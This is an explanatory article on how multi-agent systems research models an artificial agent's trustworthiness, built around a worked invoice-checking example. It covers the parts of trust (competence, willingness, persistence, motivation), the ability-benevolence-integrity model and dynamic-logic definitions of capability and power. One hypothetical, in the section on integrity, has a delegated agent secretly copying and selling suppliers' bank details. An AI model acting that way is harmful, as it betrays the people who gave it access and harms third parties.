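# Trustworthiness of artificial agents: competence, willingness, persistence and motivation

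## Trust, trustworthiness and delegation between agents

When one software agent hands a task to another, it needs grounds for expecting the task to get done. Researchers on multi-agent systems have studied those grounds since the 1990s, mostly under the name of trust. They ask what must be true of an artificial agent for another agent to be right to count on it. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone of Italy's National Research Council began publishing an influential answer in the late 1990s. They divided the question into whether the other agent can do the task, whether it intends to, whether it will keep to that intention, and what motive it has for taking on another agent's goal.

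### Agents and multi-agent systems

Researchers have never settled on one definition of an agent, but *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) offers a workable one: a computer system, situated in some environment, that can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. "Situated" means that the system takes input from its environment and changes that environment by acting. MYCIN, a medical expert system, is not situated, because a user typed in all its information and it only gave advice back. "Autonomous" means that the system can act without direct intervention from people or other agents, and controls its own internal state. A thermostat is both situated and autonomous, and so is a background program that watches a mailbox and shows an icon when new mail arrives.

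Jennings and his co-authors don't count a thermostat or a mail program as an agent, because neither is flexible. A flexible system responds in good time to changes around it, takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and interacts with other agents or with people when that helps with the work.

Agents must be able to interact to form a multi-agent system, in which they work towards a common aim, coordinate to stay out of each other's way, or negotiate. Trust becomes a serious problem when the agents have different owners and different goals. A company that wrote all the agents in its warehouse can inspect and repair a bad one, but an agent that meets a stranger's agent on a network cannot inspect or repair it.

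Suppose agent X handles a firm's accounts and must have 500 invoices checked overnight, before the morning's payments go out. X cannot check them all in time on its own. Two agents from other firms, Y and Z, offer to do the checking, and X can delegate the job to either. X cannot inspect their internal workings.

### Why the question arose in the 1990s

Early designers of cooperating agents mostly assumed that the agents would be trustworthy. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, quoted a 1985 model by Jeffrey Rosenschein in which it was "absolutely essential" that the agents be known to be trustworthy. Rosenschein acknowledged that somebody would have to extend the model to cover agents that were less than trustworthy. Nearly ten years later, Marsh found that the field still did not explicitly consider trust. Assuming trustworthiness did little harm in a laboratory,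 where researchers built all the agents and mostly wanted to study cooperation. Marsh argued that the assumption would fail outside the laboratory, where some agents would be unreliable and some malicious.

Stephen Marsh's University of Stirling thesis was the first formal treatment of trust for artificial agents. He wanted a formalism simple enough to build into an agent, so that the agent could reason about whom to ask for help and whose help to accept in a particular situation. His formulas represent trust as a quantity that an agent compares with a threshold before it cooperates. He built a testbed and ran simple trusting agents in it.

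In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) pointed to electronic trade, where an agent has to distinguish between different reasons for caution. A buyer's agent may doubt the seller or the payment system, and these doubts call for different precautions.

The setting that Marsh anticipated now exists. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI systems had begun to interact with one another autonomously, and that groups of advanced agents already handled some tasks as consequential as trading million-dollar assets. They list "commitment and trust" among seven risk factors for such systems, partly because agents that cannot make credible commitments or build reputations may fail to reach deals that would benefit everyone involved.

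### Delegating a task

In the invoice case, X is the *trustor*, the agent that has a goal and considers relying on another to reach it. Y and Z are possible *trustees*. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the *task* as a pair $g/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an action and $g$ is the state of the world it should produce. For X, $\alpha$ is checking the invoices, and $g$ is the state in which someone has flagged every faulty invoice before the payments go out.

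Either half can hold without the other. Y might work through all 500 invoices and miss the errors. Or $g$ might come about without Y's help, for example because the suppliers notice their own mistakes and withdraw the bad invoices. X can therefore be confident *that* $g$ will come true without having any trust *in* Y.

*Delegation* means giving another agent a part in one's own plan. Once X delegates the checking to Y, the rest of X's plan (the payment run) depends on Y's work. Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation", meaning the trustor's beliefs and goals that underlie the delegation. A trustor must therefore have goals and beliefs of some kind, since without a goal it has nothing at stake. Their general definition does not require the same of the trustee, although their detailed model covers only trustees that also have beliefs and intentions.

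Some recent writers define delegation more broadly. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), delegation includes not only dividing a job and handing out the pieces but also assigning authority and responsibility, and therefore accountability for the outcome. X and Y would have to settle whether Y may reject an invoice outright or only flag it, and who is accountable for a wrong payment. The narrower definition is enough for working out what X should believe about Y before handing over the work, but anyone drawing up contracts or permissions for agents needs the broader one.

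How much trust X needs also depends on the task. Tomašev et al. single out *verifiability*, the difficulty and cost of checking the result. If the task is to write a formal mathematical proof, a program can check the answer, and the delegator barely needs to trust anyone. Open-ended research is much harder to check. The invoices are somewhere in between, because X can recheck a sample in the morning, but rechecking all 500 would mean doing the job it wanted to delegate. *Reversibility* also matters, since a payment that has left the bank is harder to undo than a flag in a database.

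### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is something X has. Trustworthiness is something Y has, or lacks, whatever X happens to think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* draws the line by calling trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, put the relation into notation:

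$$T(x,y) = B_x(TW_y)$$

Here $T(x,y)$ is $x$'s trust in $y$, $TW_y$ is $y$'s trustworthiness, and $B_x$ marks a belief of $x$. Trust is therefore a belief about trustworthiness, so it can be wrong.

They then replace $TW_y$ with $TW_y(x)$, the trustworthiness of $y$ *towards* $x$. Y is equally skilled at reading invoices whoever asks, but it may be more willing to work carefully for an old customer than for a stranger. A good report from someone else who has dealt with Y is therefore weaker evidence for X than it looks.

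Trust is appropriate when an agent's belief about another's trustworthiness is accurate. Centeio Jorge and colleagues illustrate over-trust and under-trust with a car. If $x$ lets $y$ drive and $y$ lacks the skill, $x$ has over-trusted $y$, and the car may crash. Under-trust occurs when $x$ refuses a lift from $y$, who drives well, and has to walk instead.

The same can happen with the invoices. Suppose Y regularly misreads amounts in foreign currencies and X does not know it. X gives Y all the invoices. In the morning, X pays the amounts Y reported and loses money. Or suppose Z would have done the job well, but X thinks poorly of Z, keeps the work, and gets through only part of it by the deadline. This second mistake is harder to discover because X never sees the good work Z would have done. Marsh, drawing on the sociologist Diego Gambetta, observes that distrust tends to prevent the trial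 that could show it was unjustified.

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe other, less dramatic problems with both too much and too little trust. An overconfident trustor drops its controls, or leaves choices open that the trustee cannot handle. A trustor with too little confidence checks so often that it interferes with the work, or specifies the job in such detail that the trustee's own knowledge goes unused. They also distinguish a wrong belief from a reckless decision. X might judge Y's weaknesses quite accurately and still delegate because it accepts too much risk, which better information about Y would not fix.

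*Reliance* is broader than trust. To rely on something is to count on it to behave in a certain way, without assuming anything about its intentions or motives. People rely on chairs and on the weather. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but does not betray them, a comparison the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Annette Baier.

We can merely rely on people, too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A colleague who is bad at judging quantities always brings too much lunch to work, and you rely on eating the leftovers. The colleague has promised nothing, so you have no complaint if one day there are none. Now suppose that the two of you regularly eat together, the colleague tells you the plan for tomorrow's lunch, and you say how much you look forward to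 it. If the colleague then brings nothing, an apology seems due. Hawley attributes the difference to the colleague's commitment in the second case.

Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is and whether a machine can ever supply it. Baier proposed goodwill towards the trustor. Research on multi-agent systems draws a more practical distinction between trust and reliance. An agent X can rely on its own server's clock based only on the clock's past behaviour, but to trust another agent Y in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense, X also needs a view of what Y intends.

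### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

In the 1990s, what a program "intends" often referred to an identifiable part of its design. The early frameworks for trust assume something close to a *belief-desire-intention agent*, or BDI agent, which is designed around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain the three parts using an air traffic management system, a version of which was then being tested at Sydney airport.

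The system's *beliefs* are its information about the environment, such as the wind and the positions of aircraft. A belief in this sense can be an entry in a database. Its *desires* are its objectives and their priorities, such as landing one flight at 19:00, landing another at 19:01, and getting as many aircraft as possible onto the runway. These may conflict, and the system may be unable to satisfy them all. Its *intentions* are the course of action it has currently chosen.

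The need for a separate store of intentions is less obvious than the need for the other two. Rao and Georgeff's argument for it is based on time. The wind may shift while the system is still working out a landing sequence, or while the aircraft are already flying it. Classical decision theory would have the system choose again whenever the situation changes, which uses up time it needs for acting. A conventional program would finish the original sequence even if the wind had made it a bad one. A BDI agent keeps to its chosen plan and reconsiders it only when something significant changes. This makes its behaviour more stable, and it lets another agent ask definite questions, such as whether Y has adopted the intention to check the invoices and what would make Y drop it.

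A *language-model agent* is built from a large language model, which is a system trained on text, and a control program that runs around it. Tomašev and colleagues describe such agents as combining memory, planning and reasoning, self-critique and the use of tools. None of these is a dedicated store of intentions like the one an engineer can locate in a BDI agent. The agent may write out a plan, but the model then processes that plan as text along with the rest of its input, and the next step depends on how it processes all of it. Anyone who wants to know what the agent intends therefore has to infer much of the answer from what it writes and does.

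### Trust as a probability

The trustor could try to ignore this inner structure and estimate only how likely the other agent is to do what it is trusted to do.

According to Marsh, the psychologist Morton Deutsch proposed a definition in 1962 that already involved some calculation. On this definition, a person makes a trusting choice when the path taken can lead to a good or a bad result, the result depends on somebody else's behaviour, and the bad result would do more harm than the good one would do good. Later writers mostly kept the first two conditions and questioned the third. It implies that X would not be trusting Y if a botched night's checking did less harm than a successful one did good. Marsh's formalism drops this condition. Castelfranchi and Falcone also reject it, because they think small risks still call for some trust, only less of it. They treat trust as a matter of degree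 and only the decision to delegate as all-or-nothing.

Gambetta gave the probabilistic view of trust its standard form in *Can We Trust Trust?*, the closing essay of a collection on trust that he edited in 1988. In the definition that Marsh quotes, trust is "a particular level of the subjective probability" with which one agent expects another agent or group to perform a particular action. This probability, a number between 0 and 1, is subjective because it reflects what the trustor knows, so two trustors can assign different numbers to the same trustee without either reasoning incorrectly.

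Gambetta attaches two conditions to the trustor's estimate. First, the trustor must form it before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it can ever do so. If X watched Y check each invoice, X would not need the estimate. Second, the action must affect what the trustor itself does. Marsh gives the example of a man deciding whether to let an office mate post a letter for him. The man may also trust his bank manager, but that trust does not affect his decision about the letter.

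Gambetta's definition appeals to engineers because X can compute with a probability, revise it as evidence comes in, and put Y and Z on the same scale. The definition leaves out Y's reasons for doing the work, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia groups Gambetta with the "risk-assessment views", whose critics complain that they leave no difference between trusting and merely relying. That difference might not matter to a program choosing a contractor. It is more likely to matter that a single probability doesn't show why X doubts an agent. X could arrive at the same figure for Y because it doubts Y's skill and for Z because it doubts that Z intends to do the work at all. Castelfranchi and Falcone's objection to a single probability begins with cases like this.

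## How trustworthiness is divided into parts

The objection depends on an account of what determines the probability. Castelfranchi and Falcone began to develop one in *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998), where "MAS" stands for multi-agent systems. They started with the simplest case, relying on an object or tool, and worked up to social trust, which draws on morality and reputation. Their 2000 paper, which contains the objection, lists seven beliefs behind a trustor's trust in another agent.

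### The seven beliefs

In the invoice case, Castelfranchi and Falcone's seven beliefs come to this:

1. *Competence*: Y can produce the result X needs, so it has a useful part to play in X's plan.
2. *Disposition*: Y will actually do what X needs.
3. *Dependence*: X needs Y for the job ("strong" dependence), or at least does better with Y than without it ("weak" dependence).
4. *Fulfilment*: the night will end with every faulty invoice flagged, thanks to Y.
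5. *Willingness*: Y has decided to check the invoices and intends to do it.
6. *Persistence*: Y's intention is stable. Y has no serious conflict about the job that could change its mind, and it is not unpredictable by character.
7. *Self-confidence*: Y knows that it can check invoices.

Disposition applies to anything X might rely on, including a script that runs every night at midnight, which needs a working clock but no intention. An agent with intentions acts only if it intends to, and finishes only if it keeps intending to. For such a trustee, willingness and persistence together make up disposition. Once X has checked those two, X doesn't need to check disposition separately, so there are fewer than seven separate things to investigate.

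Self-confidence overlaps with the other beliefs too. In 2000, Castelfranchi and Falcone justified including it only by saying that it is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself. They gave a better reason in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022). An agent will not decide to pursue a goal unless it believes, at least to some degree, that it can reach it. An agent that doesn't know it has an ability can't use it, and so does not really have the power to do the task. Suppose Z has a tool for reading scanned invoices but no record that the tool exists. Z will turn the scans away, so X is no better off than with an agent that lacks the tool.

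The paper also discusses motivation, which is not a numbered item on this list. Castelfranchi and Falcone include the trustee's morality, "and in general motivations", among the things that trust is about. They also divide a trustee's internal powers into those of competence and those of motivation. In a passage from their 2001 chapter on social trust, quoted by the digital records research project InterPARES Trust, they describe a stronger form of trust in which the trustor senses the trustee's benevolence, or its intention to adopt the trustor's goals and interests. That feeling supports a belief that the trustee will do no harm.

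### Durante's version for artificial agents

*What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* (Durante, 2010) lists motivation separately. Massimo Durante restated the theory to examine whether trust can apply to autonomous software at all, using drafts that Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote in 2007 and 2008. His version has six parts: competence, willingness, persistence, dependence, fulfilment and motivation.

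Disposition is no longer included, and self-confidence is now a component of competence, along with skills, know-how, expertise and knowledge. Willingness is slightly broader and covers the trustee's real intention to do the task and its readiness, by which Durante means that it has organised itself to start. Persistence is steadiness in that intention. Motivation is the set of reasons that can persuade the trustee to adopt the goal, such as concern for the goal, friendship, altruism, reciprocity and cooperation. Durante argues that these qualities need not be limited to humans, and he compares them with a list of features that computer scientists attribute to autonomous agents.

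Durante files all six parts under the trustee's qualities and defects, but dependence and fulfilment don't fit there. Suppose that X rents a faster server this afternoon and can now check all 500 invoices itself, more cheaply than Y would. X no longer depends on Y, although nothing about Y has changed. The 2022 paper makes this explicit. For a task $\tau$, X believes that it depends on Y when

$$\mathrm{Bel}_X(\mathrm{LoPow}(X,\tau)) \wedge \mathrm{Bel}_X(\mathrm{Pow}(Y,\tau))$$

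where $\mathrm{Pow}(Y,\tau)$ means that Y has the abilities and resources to carry out the task, $\mathrm{LoPow}(X,\tau)$ means that X does not, and $\mathrm{Bel}_X$ marks a belief of X. The belief about Y's power mostly repeats the competence belief. What dependence adds is X's belief about its own lack of power, and X can be wrong about that. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that an agent may rely on others who are unable to help while being perfectly able to do the job alone.

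Fulfilment is a forecast that X makes after considering everything else, including its own circumstances and luck. But Durante ties it to one fact about the trustee, saying that the trustor expects success because the trustee clearly understands what the goal consists of. Y would misunderstand the goal, for example, if it checked the arithmetic on every invoice when X wanted it to find duplicates. If fulfilment is not part of trustworthiness, then understanding the task has to count as part of competence.

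Four of Durante's parts describe the trustee, Y: competence, willingness, persistence and motivation. Dependence also matters to the decision of the trustor, X, who has no reason to delegate without it, but X could not learn of it by examining Y.

### Internal and external attribution

A competent, willing and persistent agent with a good motive can still fail if the network goes down. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore separate *internal attribution*, which explains expected success by the trustee's own qualities, from *external attribution*, which explains it by the circumstances. These circumstances include the opportunities and resources the trustee needs, and the absence of obstacles and interference. They count only the internal part as trust *in* the trustee in the strict sense.

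The distinction affects what X may conclude from a good record. Suppose Y has finished 95 of its last 100 jobs on time. X can use this record to make a prediction, but Durante quotes Castelfranchi and Falcone as insisting that trust requires more than a prediction based on an observed frequency. X must also base the prediction on Y's qualities. If Y had easy jobs and a fast connection on all of those nights, the record is mostly evidence about the conditions, and Y may be late more often when they are worse.

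The two kinds of attribution can partly make up for each other. In a safe and reliable environment, X needs less trust in Y before delegating. If X has great trust in Y, it can accept a riskier environment with less monitoring. The two also affect each other. Part of Y's skill is noticing problems and finding ways around them, so if X thinks highly of Y, it will worry less about obstacles. X may also lower its opinion of Y after learning of a specific obstacle, such as a corrupted archive, that it doubts Y can cope with.

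Contracts and surveillance belong on the external side. Castelfranchi and Falcone call them different facets of trust and object to the common description of them as substitutes for it. Durante imagines a producer who has hired a band. She can sign a contract that compensates her if the band doesn't turn up, or use playback so that the concert goes ahead even if the band is in no state to play. If she wants to show that the band is great live, neither will help, and she has to trust the musicians. Unlike Castelfranchi and Falcone, Durante associates the contract and the playback with distrust between the parties, although he grants that a contract still requires trust in whoever enforces it.

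Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word. Both accounts agree that X can raise its chance of a good outcome without thinking any better of Y. The band example shows a limit to this, because some goals consist in the trustee's own performance, which no safeguard can provide. In invoice checking, by contrast, X would be content with any process that found the errors.

### The case against a single probability

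The economist Oliver Williamson wanted to remove the word "trust" from the study of commerce. In passages that Castelfranchi and Falcone quote, he argues that businesspeople who accept a risk have weighed hazards, safeguards and net benefits, and that "reference to trust adds nothing" to this description. He would keep the word for family, friends and lovers.

Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that if trust is only a subjective probability, as in Gambetta's definition, the notion is redundant and even misleading, but they deny that trust is only that. Williamson claims that economics already has a more parsimonious description. They reply that a description is sufficient or insufficient only for some purpose. For example, the probability of an accident may be good enough for pricing an insurance policy but useless to someone trying to prevent the accident.

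To illustrate their positive argument with numbers, suppose X puts the chance of success at 54% for both agents. Y has a 90% chance of doing its part well, but it must fetch the invoices from an unreliable archive and has only a 60% chance of getting complete files. Z has a 90% chance of getting complete files from its own archive but only a 60% chance of doing its part well. If the two factors are independent, each agent's overall chance is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$.

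Castelfranchi and Falcone say that a trustor may choose differently in two cases with the same odds of success. Some people will happily back someone they admire in a nearly impossible task but refuse to back someone they doubt in an easy one. This is a plausible claim about people, but it gives the trustor no reason to prefer one to the other, and anyone who thinks equal odds deserve equal treatment will regard the difference as a quirk.

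Their argument about remedies is stronger. If the trouble is external, X should provide protections and guarantees or prevent the interference. If it is internal, X has to work on the trustee's motivation, its disposition towards X, or its competence and self-confidence. X could improve its chances with Y by repairing the archive, but this would do little for Z, which needs better software or perhaps a better reason to be careful. If X knows only the figure of 54%, it cannot tell which of these remedies is needed.

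A bare probability also gives no guidance about which information to look for. Castelfranchi and Falcone adapt an example that Williamson discussed, in which a girl may be at risk from the young man accompanying her, by adding her anxious father, Mr Brown. He will ask his son, who goes to the same school as the young man, about the young man's education, character and morality. He won't ask for the probability of an assault, or about the young man's artistic talent or the colour of his car. A theory of trust should explain why the answers to some questions ought to change the estimate and others ought not to, which a theory that starts from the finished probability cannot do.

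They add that economists can fit only some of the relevant facts into their framework. Economists have to treat friendship, promises and norms as rewards or penalties that make one action more attractive than another. Training does not fit, because it makes success more likely without changing what the trustee wants. This criticism is fair for a model in which the only uncertainty is about the trustee's choice, but less fair for probability theory in general, which can easily include a separate variable for skill.

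### Does a decision-maker need more than the final number?

A decision theorist could reply that all this concerns how X arrives at its estimate. Once X has the estimate, the parts have done their work. Let a successful night be worth 100 to X and a failed one cost it 50. With either agent, the expected value of delegating is

$$0.54 \times 100 - 0.46 \times 50 = 31$$

and X should be indifferent between Y and Z. Castelfranchi and Falcone do not really dispute the role of the number here. They say themselves that the trustor decides on the basis of its estimate of risk and opportunity.

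The reply works if X can only accept or refuse each agent as it stands, but usually X can do more. Suppose X can pay 10 to repair either archive. Repairing Y's would raise the chance of complete files from it to 90% and Y's overall chance of success to 81%, giving an expected value of 61.5 after the cost of the repair. For Z, even a perfect archive would raise the overall chance only to 60%, and the expected value would drop to 30. X should pay for the repair and choose Y, but it cannot work this out if it knows only that each agent's overall chance of success is 54% before any repair.

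The decision theorist can correctly treat "Y with a repaired archive" as a further option with its own probability, but X needed the separate parts of trustworthiness to calculate that probability. X also needs them when the task changes. If tomorrow's invoices arrive as clean files by e-mail, X no longer has to worry about Y's archive but still has to worry about Z's skill.

Some failures can also do more harm than others. An agent that never meant to do the work may leave the invoices untouched, and X will notice by morning. An agent that misreads amounts returns a finished report containing mistakes, and X may pay the wrong sums before anyone finds out. X could estimate the probability and harm of each kind of failure separately, but then it would no longer be using a single probability.

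The argument therefore counts against representing trust as a single probability, but not against using probabilities at all. Castelfranchi and Falcone themselves calculate a degree of trust by multiplying numbers for its separate parts. Some of their followers, Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues (a group that includes Castelfranchi), object that representing trust numerically loses important properties. They offer a qualitative logical analysis based on goals, capability, power and willingness.

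The argument also does not show that competence, willingness, persistence and motivation are the right parts, because any division whose parts had different remedies and different evidence would pass the same test. Organisational researchers have a well-known division that does not fully match this one.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed the *ability-benevolence-integrity model* in 1995 to explain trust within organisations. Centeio Jorge and colleagues quote their definitions of the three parts. Ability is the skills, competencies and characteristics that let someone have influence in a specific domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do good to the trustor, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee follows principles the trustor finds acceptable.

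Ability, benevolence and integrity are all the trustor's perceptions of the trustee, so the model describes trust. *Wasabi* (Singh and Singh, 2022) turns it into a model of trustworthiness by treating the three as properties of the trustee itself. In this version, a trustee with ability promotes the trustor's goals, one with benevolence promotes the trustor's interests, and one with integrity promotes the trustor's values. The paper adds that the three are not perfectly independent.

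| Four-part account | Ability-benevolence-integrity model | How far they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ability | Closely. Both are about skill in a particular area. |
| Willingness | No separate part | Y may wish X well and still have no intention of doing this job. |
| Persistence | No separate part | Integrity covers it only where dropping the job would breach a principle. |
| Motivation | Benevolence | Partly. Motivation includes reciprocity, while benevolence excludes the profit motive. |
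| No separate part | Integrity | Castelfranchi and Falcone mention morality, but only as one kind of motivation. |

The difference between motivation and benevolence matters for commercial agents. Y may check X's invoices carefully because it wants X's business next month. In the four-part account, this is a good motive, and X only has to judge how long it will last. Under Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition, however, it is not evidence of benevolence.

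Singh and Singh also use "benevolence" more broadly than the 1995 definition suggests. They support their model with ten American court cases, reasoning that judges and juries examine disputes about trustworthiness more closely than survey respondents do. In *United States v. Lawter*, a Coast Guard helicopter crew lowered a cable to a woman whose boat had sunk. The crew did not follow the standard procedure of securing her to it, and she fell to her death. Singh and Singh classify the case under benevolence because the rescuers failed to meet a duty of care they had taken on. A trustor using the four-part account would probably have faulted the crew's competence rather than their willingness or motivation, and the remedy would have been training.

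Persistence is the clearest gap in the ability-benevolence-integrity model. Y could be skilled, well disposed towards X and scrupulously honest, but lose its list of open jobs whenever its operator restarts it. If a restart at three in the morning makes Y abandon the invoices, Y has broken no principle. X still needs to know about this problem beforehand, but it doesn't clearly belong under ability, benevolence or integrity.

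A more serious problem is that the four parts leave out integrity. Suppose Y can check the invoices, intends to, will finish the job, and wants X's future business. Y also copies the suppliers' bank details and sells them. X judged all four parts correctly and the task gets done, but X was still wrong to give Y access to the files. The four parts only cover how Y approaches the assigned task, and the harm came from something Y did outside it.

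*A Belief-Based Model of Trust* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2004) lists "unharmfulness" as a component alongside competence and disposition, which would cover at least part of this case. Another option is to write the prohibition into the task, so that the goal becomes a set of checked invoices whose contents nobody else has seen. This works for harms that X thinks of in advance.

It works less well when the harm falls on somebody other than X. Singh and Singh discuss the Tarasoff case, in which a patient told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later did so. California's Supreme Court allowed her parents to sue the psychiatrist for failing to warn her or them. Singh and Singh describe this as a conflict between being trustworthy to a client and to society. A trustor's beliefs about its own task would not reveal such a conflict, because the trustor might want an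 agent that keeps every secret.

Singh and Singh conclude that the law puts most weight on integrity and least on ability, whereas companies' published lists of properties for trustworthy AI give more weight to ability. Ten cases chosen to illustrate a model are weak evidence for a claim about the law as a whole, and Singh and Singh acknowledge that they scored the companies' lists by their own intuitions. Still, the contrast fits the purposes of the two schemes. Courts mostly see people who have already been harmed, often by someone capable of behaving better, whereas X has to choose a contractor by this evening and worries first about whether the invoices will get checked.

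## Competence to do the task

"Y can check X's invoices" may mean that Y is able to go through them, that going through them will catch the faulty ones, or that tonight's conditions allow Y to do it. Any of these can be true while the others are false. A trustor that doesn't distinguish between them will often misjudge why a job failed, and so what to change before the next one.

### Capability, power and opportunity

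In *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, including Hübner and Castelfranchi, formally define *capability* (being able to perform the action) and *power* (being able to reach the goal by performing it). On their reading of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, agent $i$ trusts agent $j$ to do $\alpha$ to achieve a goal $\varphi$ when $i$ has that goal and believes that $j$ is capable of $\alpha$, has the power to achieve $\varphi$ by doing $\alpha$, and intends to do $\alpha$.

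They write the definitions in dynamic logic, a logic of actions and their effects. Its basic formula, $\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi$, means that $\varphi$ is true after every possible execution of $\alpha$ by $j$. The formula covers every execution because the same action can go in different ways. For example, Y might take the invoices in a different order, or read a smudged figure as a 3 or an 8.

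The definition of capability is

$$\mathrm{OccCap}(j,\alpha) \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=} \neg\,\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot$$

"Occ" stands for "occurrent", meaning here and now. The symbol $\bot$ is a statement that is always false, so it can hold after every execution of $\alpha$ only if there are no executions. With the negation sign, the formula means that there is at least one way for $j$ to carry out $\alpha$. Y is capable of checking the invoices tonight if there is some possible course of events in which it goes through them, whatever it finds or misses.

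Power is

$$\mathrm{OccPower}(j,\alpha,\varphi) \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=} \mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi$$

In words, $\varphi$ is true after $j$ carries out $\alpha$, however $j$ does it. Y has the power to protect X's payments by checking the invoices if every way of doing the check flags all the faulty ones. If Y could go through all 500 invoices and overlook a duplicate, Y has the capability but not the power. This notion is narrower than $\mathrm{Pow}$ in Falcone and Castelfranchi's 2022 paper, which covered both abilities and resources.

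A trustor has to test both whether an agent can carry out a task and whether it has the power to bring about the result. Suppose agent Y is meant to check invoices but cannot open the files. There are then no executions of the check, so any statement about all of them is true by default. Under the definition of power, Y therefore has the power to get every faulty invoice flagged, and a trustor that tested only for power would approve Y even though it cannot do the task.

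The definition of power is also very strict, because $j$ fails it if even one possible run contains one missed invoice. Herzig and colleagues mention a more elaborate version in which $j$'s action only has to raise the probability of $\varphi$. That version is too lenient for X, since even a careless check usually raises the probability a little. X wants a high probability of success, but requiring that brings numbers back into an analysis that was supposed to be qualitative.

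So far the definitions apply only to the present moment. For a trustor that wants to know what an agent can do in general, there are conditional versions:

$$\mathrm{CondCap}(j,\alpha) \overset{\mathrm{def}}{=} \mathrm{Henceforth}\,(\kappa \rightarrow \mathrm{OccCap}(j,\alpha))$$

This means that from now on, whenever condition $\kappa$ holds, $j$ is capable of $\alpha$. Conditional power has the same form, with its own condition. Herzig and colleagues illustrate the two conditions with a seller who posts a product to a buyer. To send the parcel, the seller must not be sick and must have an address for the buyer, even a wrong one. For the parcel to arrive, the address must be right and the postal service must not be on strike.

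*Opportunity*, the outside conditions and resources that a trustee needs, has no formula of its own in this logic. The strike belongs to the condition for power, and a closed post office would belong to the condition for capability. Castelfranchi and Falcone divide things differently. When they calculate a degree of trust, they use one term for Y's ability to perform the action and another for its opportunity to reach the goal by performing it. Combining the two divisions gives four ways for the invoice job to fail:

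| | The cause is in Y | The cause is in the circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Y cannot carry out the check | Y has no tool for reading scanned invoices | The archive that holds the files is offline |
| Y carries out the check, but X pays faulty invoices | Y misreads amounts in foreign currencies | X gave Y last year's price list |

### Is competence internal or external?

Herzig and colleagues class capability and power under external attribution and only intention under internal attribution, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone count competence as internal. Castelfranchi co-authored both classifications.

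The two papers use "internal" differently. In the logical paper, internal trust is trust in the other agent's good will, which does not include skill. The formula $\neg\,\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\bot$ is false of Y tonight if the archive is offline or if Y has no tool for reading scans. The logic therefore distinguishes the two rows of the table but not the columns.

X needs the internal and external columns to decide what to do. Herzig and colleagues' classification would count both Y's unreliable archive and Z's mistakes in the earlier example as external, although repairing an archive would help only with Y's problem. Drawing the line at good will is more useful for deciding afterwards whether to blame an agent, but for choosing a contractor it makes more sense to count competence as internal.

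With language-model agents, it is harder to separate the agent from its circumstances. Y's owner may supply the model, while X supplies the tools, permissions and instructions. There is some evidence that success depends partly on who gives the instructions. Anthropic's *Economic Research* examined people's sessions with the company's language model, Claude, and counted a session as successful if it accomplished what the person set out to do, with verifiable evidence such as passing tests. Sessions succeeded more often when the person knew more about the subject. However, the difference between intermediate and expert users was modest, and on coding tasks people in every major occupation did nearly as well as software engineers. Experts may also bring different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their instructions. It still gives X a reason to put slightly less weight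 on another client's success with Y if that client knows much more about accounts than X does.

### Self-confidence

Some failures of competence come from what an agent doesn't know about itself. Herzig and colleagues give the example of a thief in front of a safe. He is able to turn the dial to any number, and one combination would open the door, but he doesn't have the power to open the safe unless he knows which. They leave this out of their main definition, while granting that a better one would require both

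$$\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Bel}_j\,\mathrm{After}_{j:\alpha}\,\varphi$$

so that the action would achieve the goal and the agent believes that it would.

This comes close to *self-confidence* in Castelfranchi and Falcone's list, which is X's belief that Y knows it can do the task. An agent without this knowledge may never try, like Z with its forgotten scanning tool. The opposite mistake can be worse for X. If Y wrongly believes that it can handle the invoices, it accepts them when it should decline, and X may not find out until morning, when it is too late to send them to Z. Self-confidence in Castelfranchi and Falcone's sense excludes this mistake, because an agent can only *know* that it can do a task if it can.

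Agents have degrees of confidence, which can be more or less accurate. An agent is well *calibrated* if its stated chances of success match how often it succeeds. For example, it completes about 70% of the jobs to which it gives a 70% chance. An agent that says "90%" before each of 100 jobs and completes 60 is overconfident.

Calibration alone is not much help in deciding which jobs to hand over. Suppose Y says "60%" before every one of those 100 jobs. It is then perfectly calibrated, but X has learned nothing about which 40 will fail. Z also completes 60 of 100 jobs on average, but it says "95%" before half of them and "25%" before the other half, and is right about both groups. Let a success again be worth 100 to X and a failure cost it 50. Delegating all the jobs to Y has an expected value of

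$$100 \times (0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 50) = 4000$$

With Z, X can delegate only the 50 promising jobs and keep back the rest, for

$$50 \times (0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 50) = 4625$$

The extra 625 comes entirely from the jobs X did not delegate. Y and Z do the work equally well, but Z predicts its own results more accurately.

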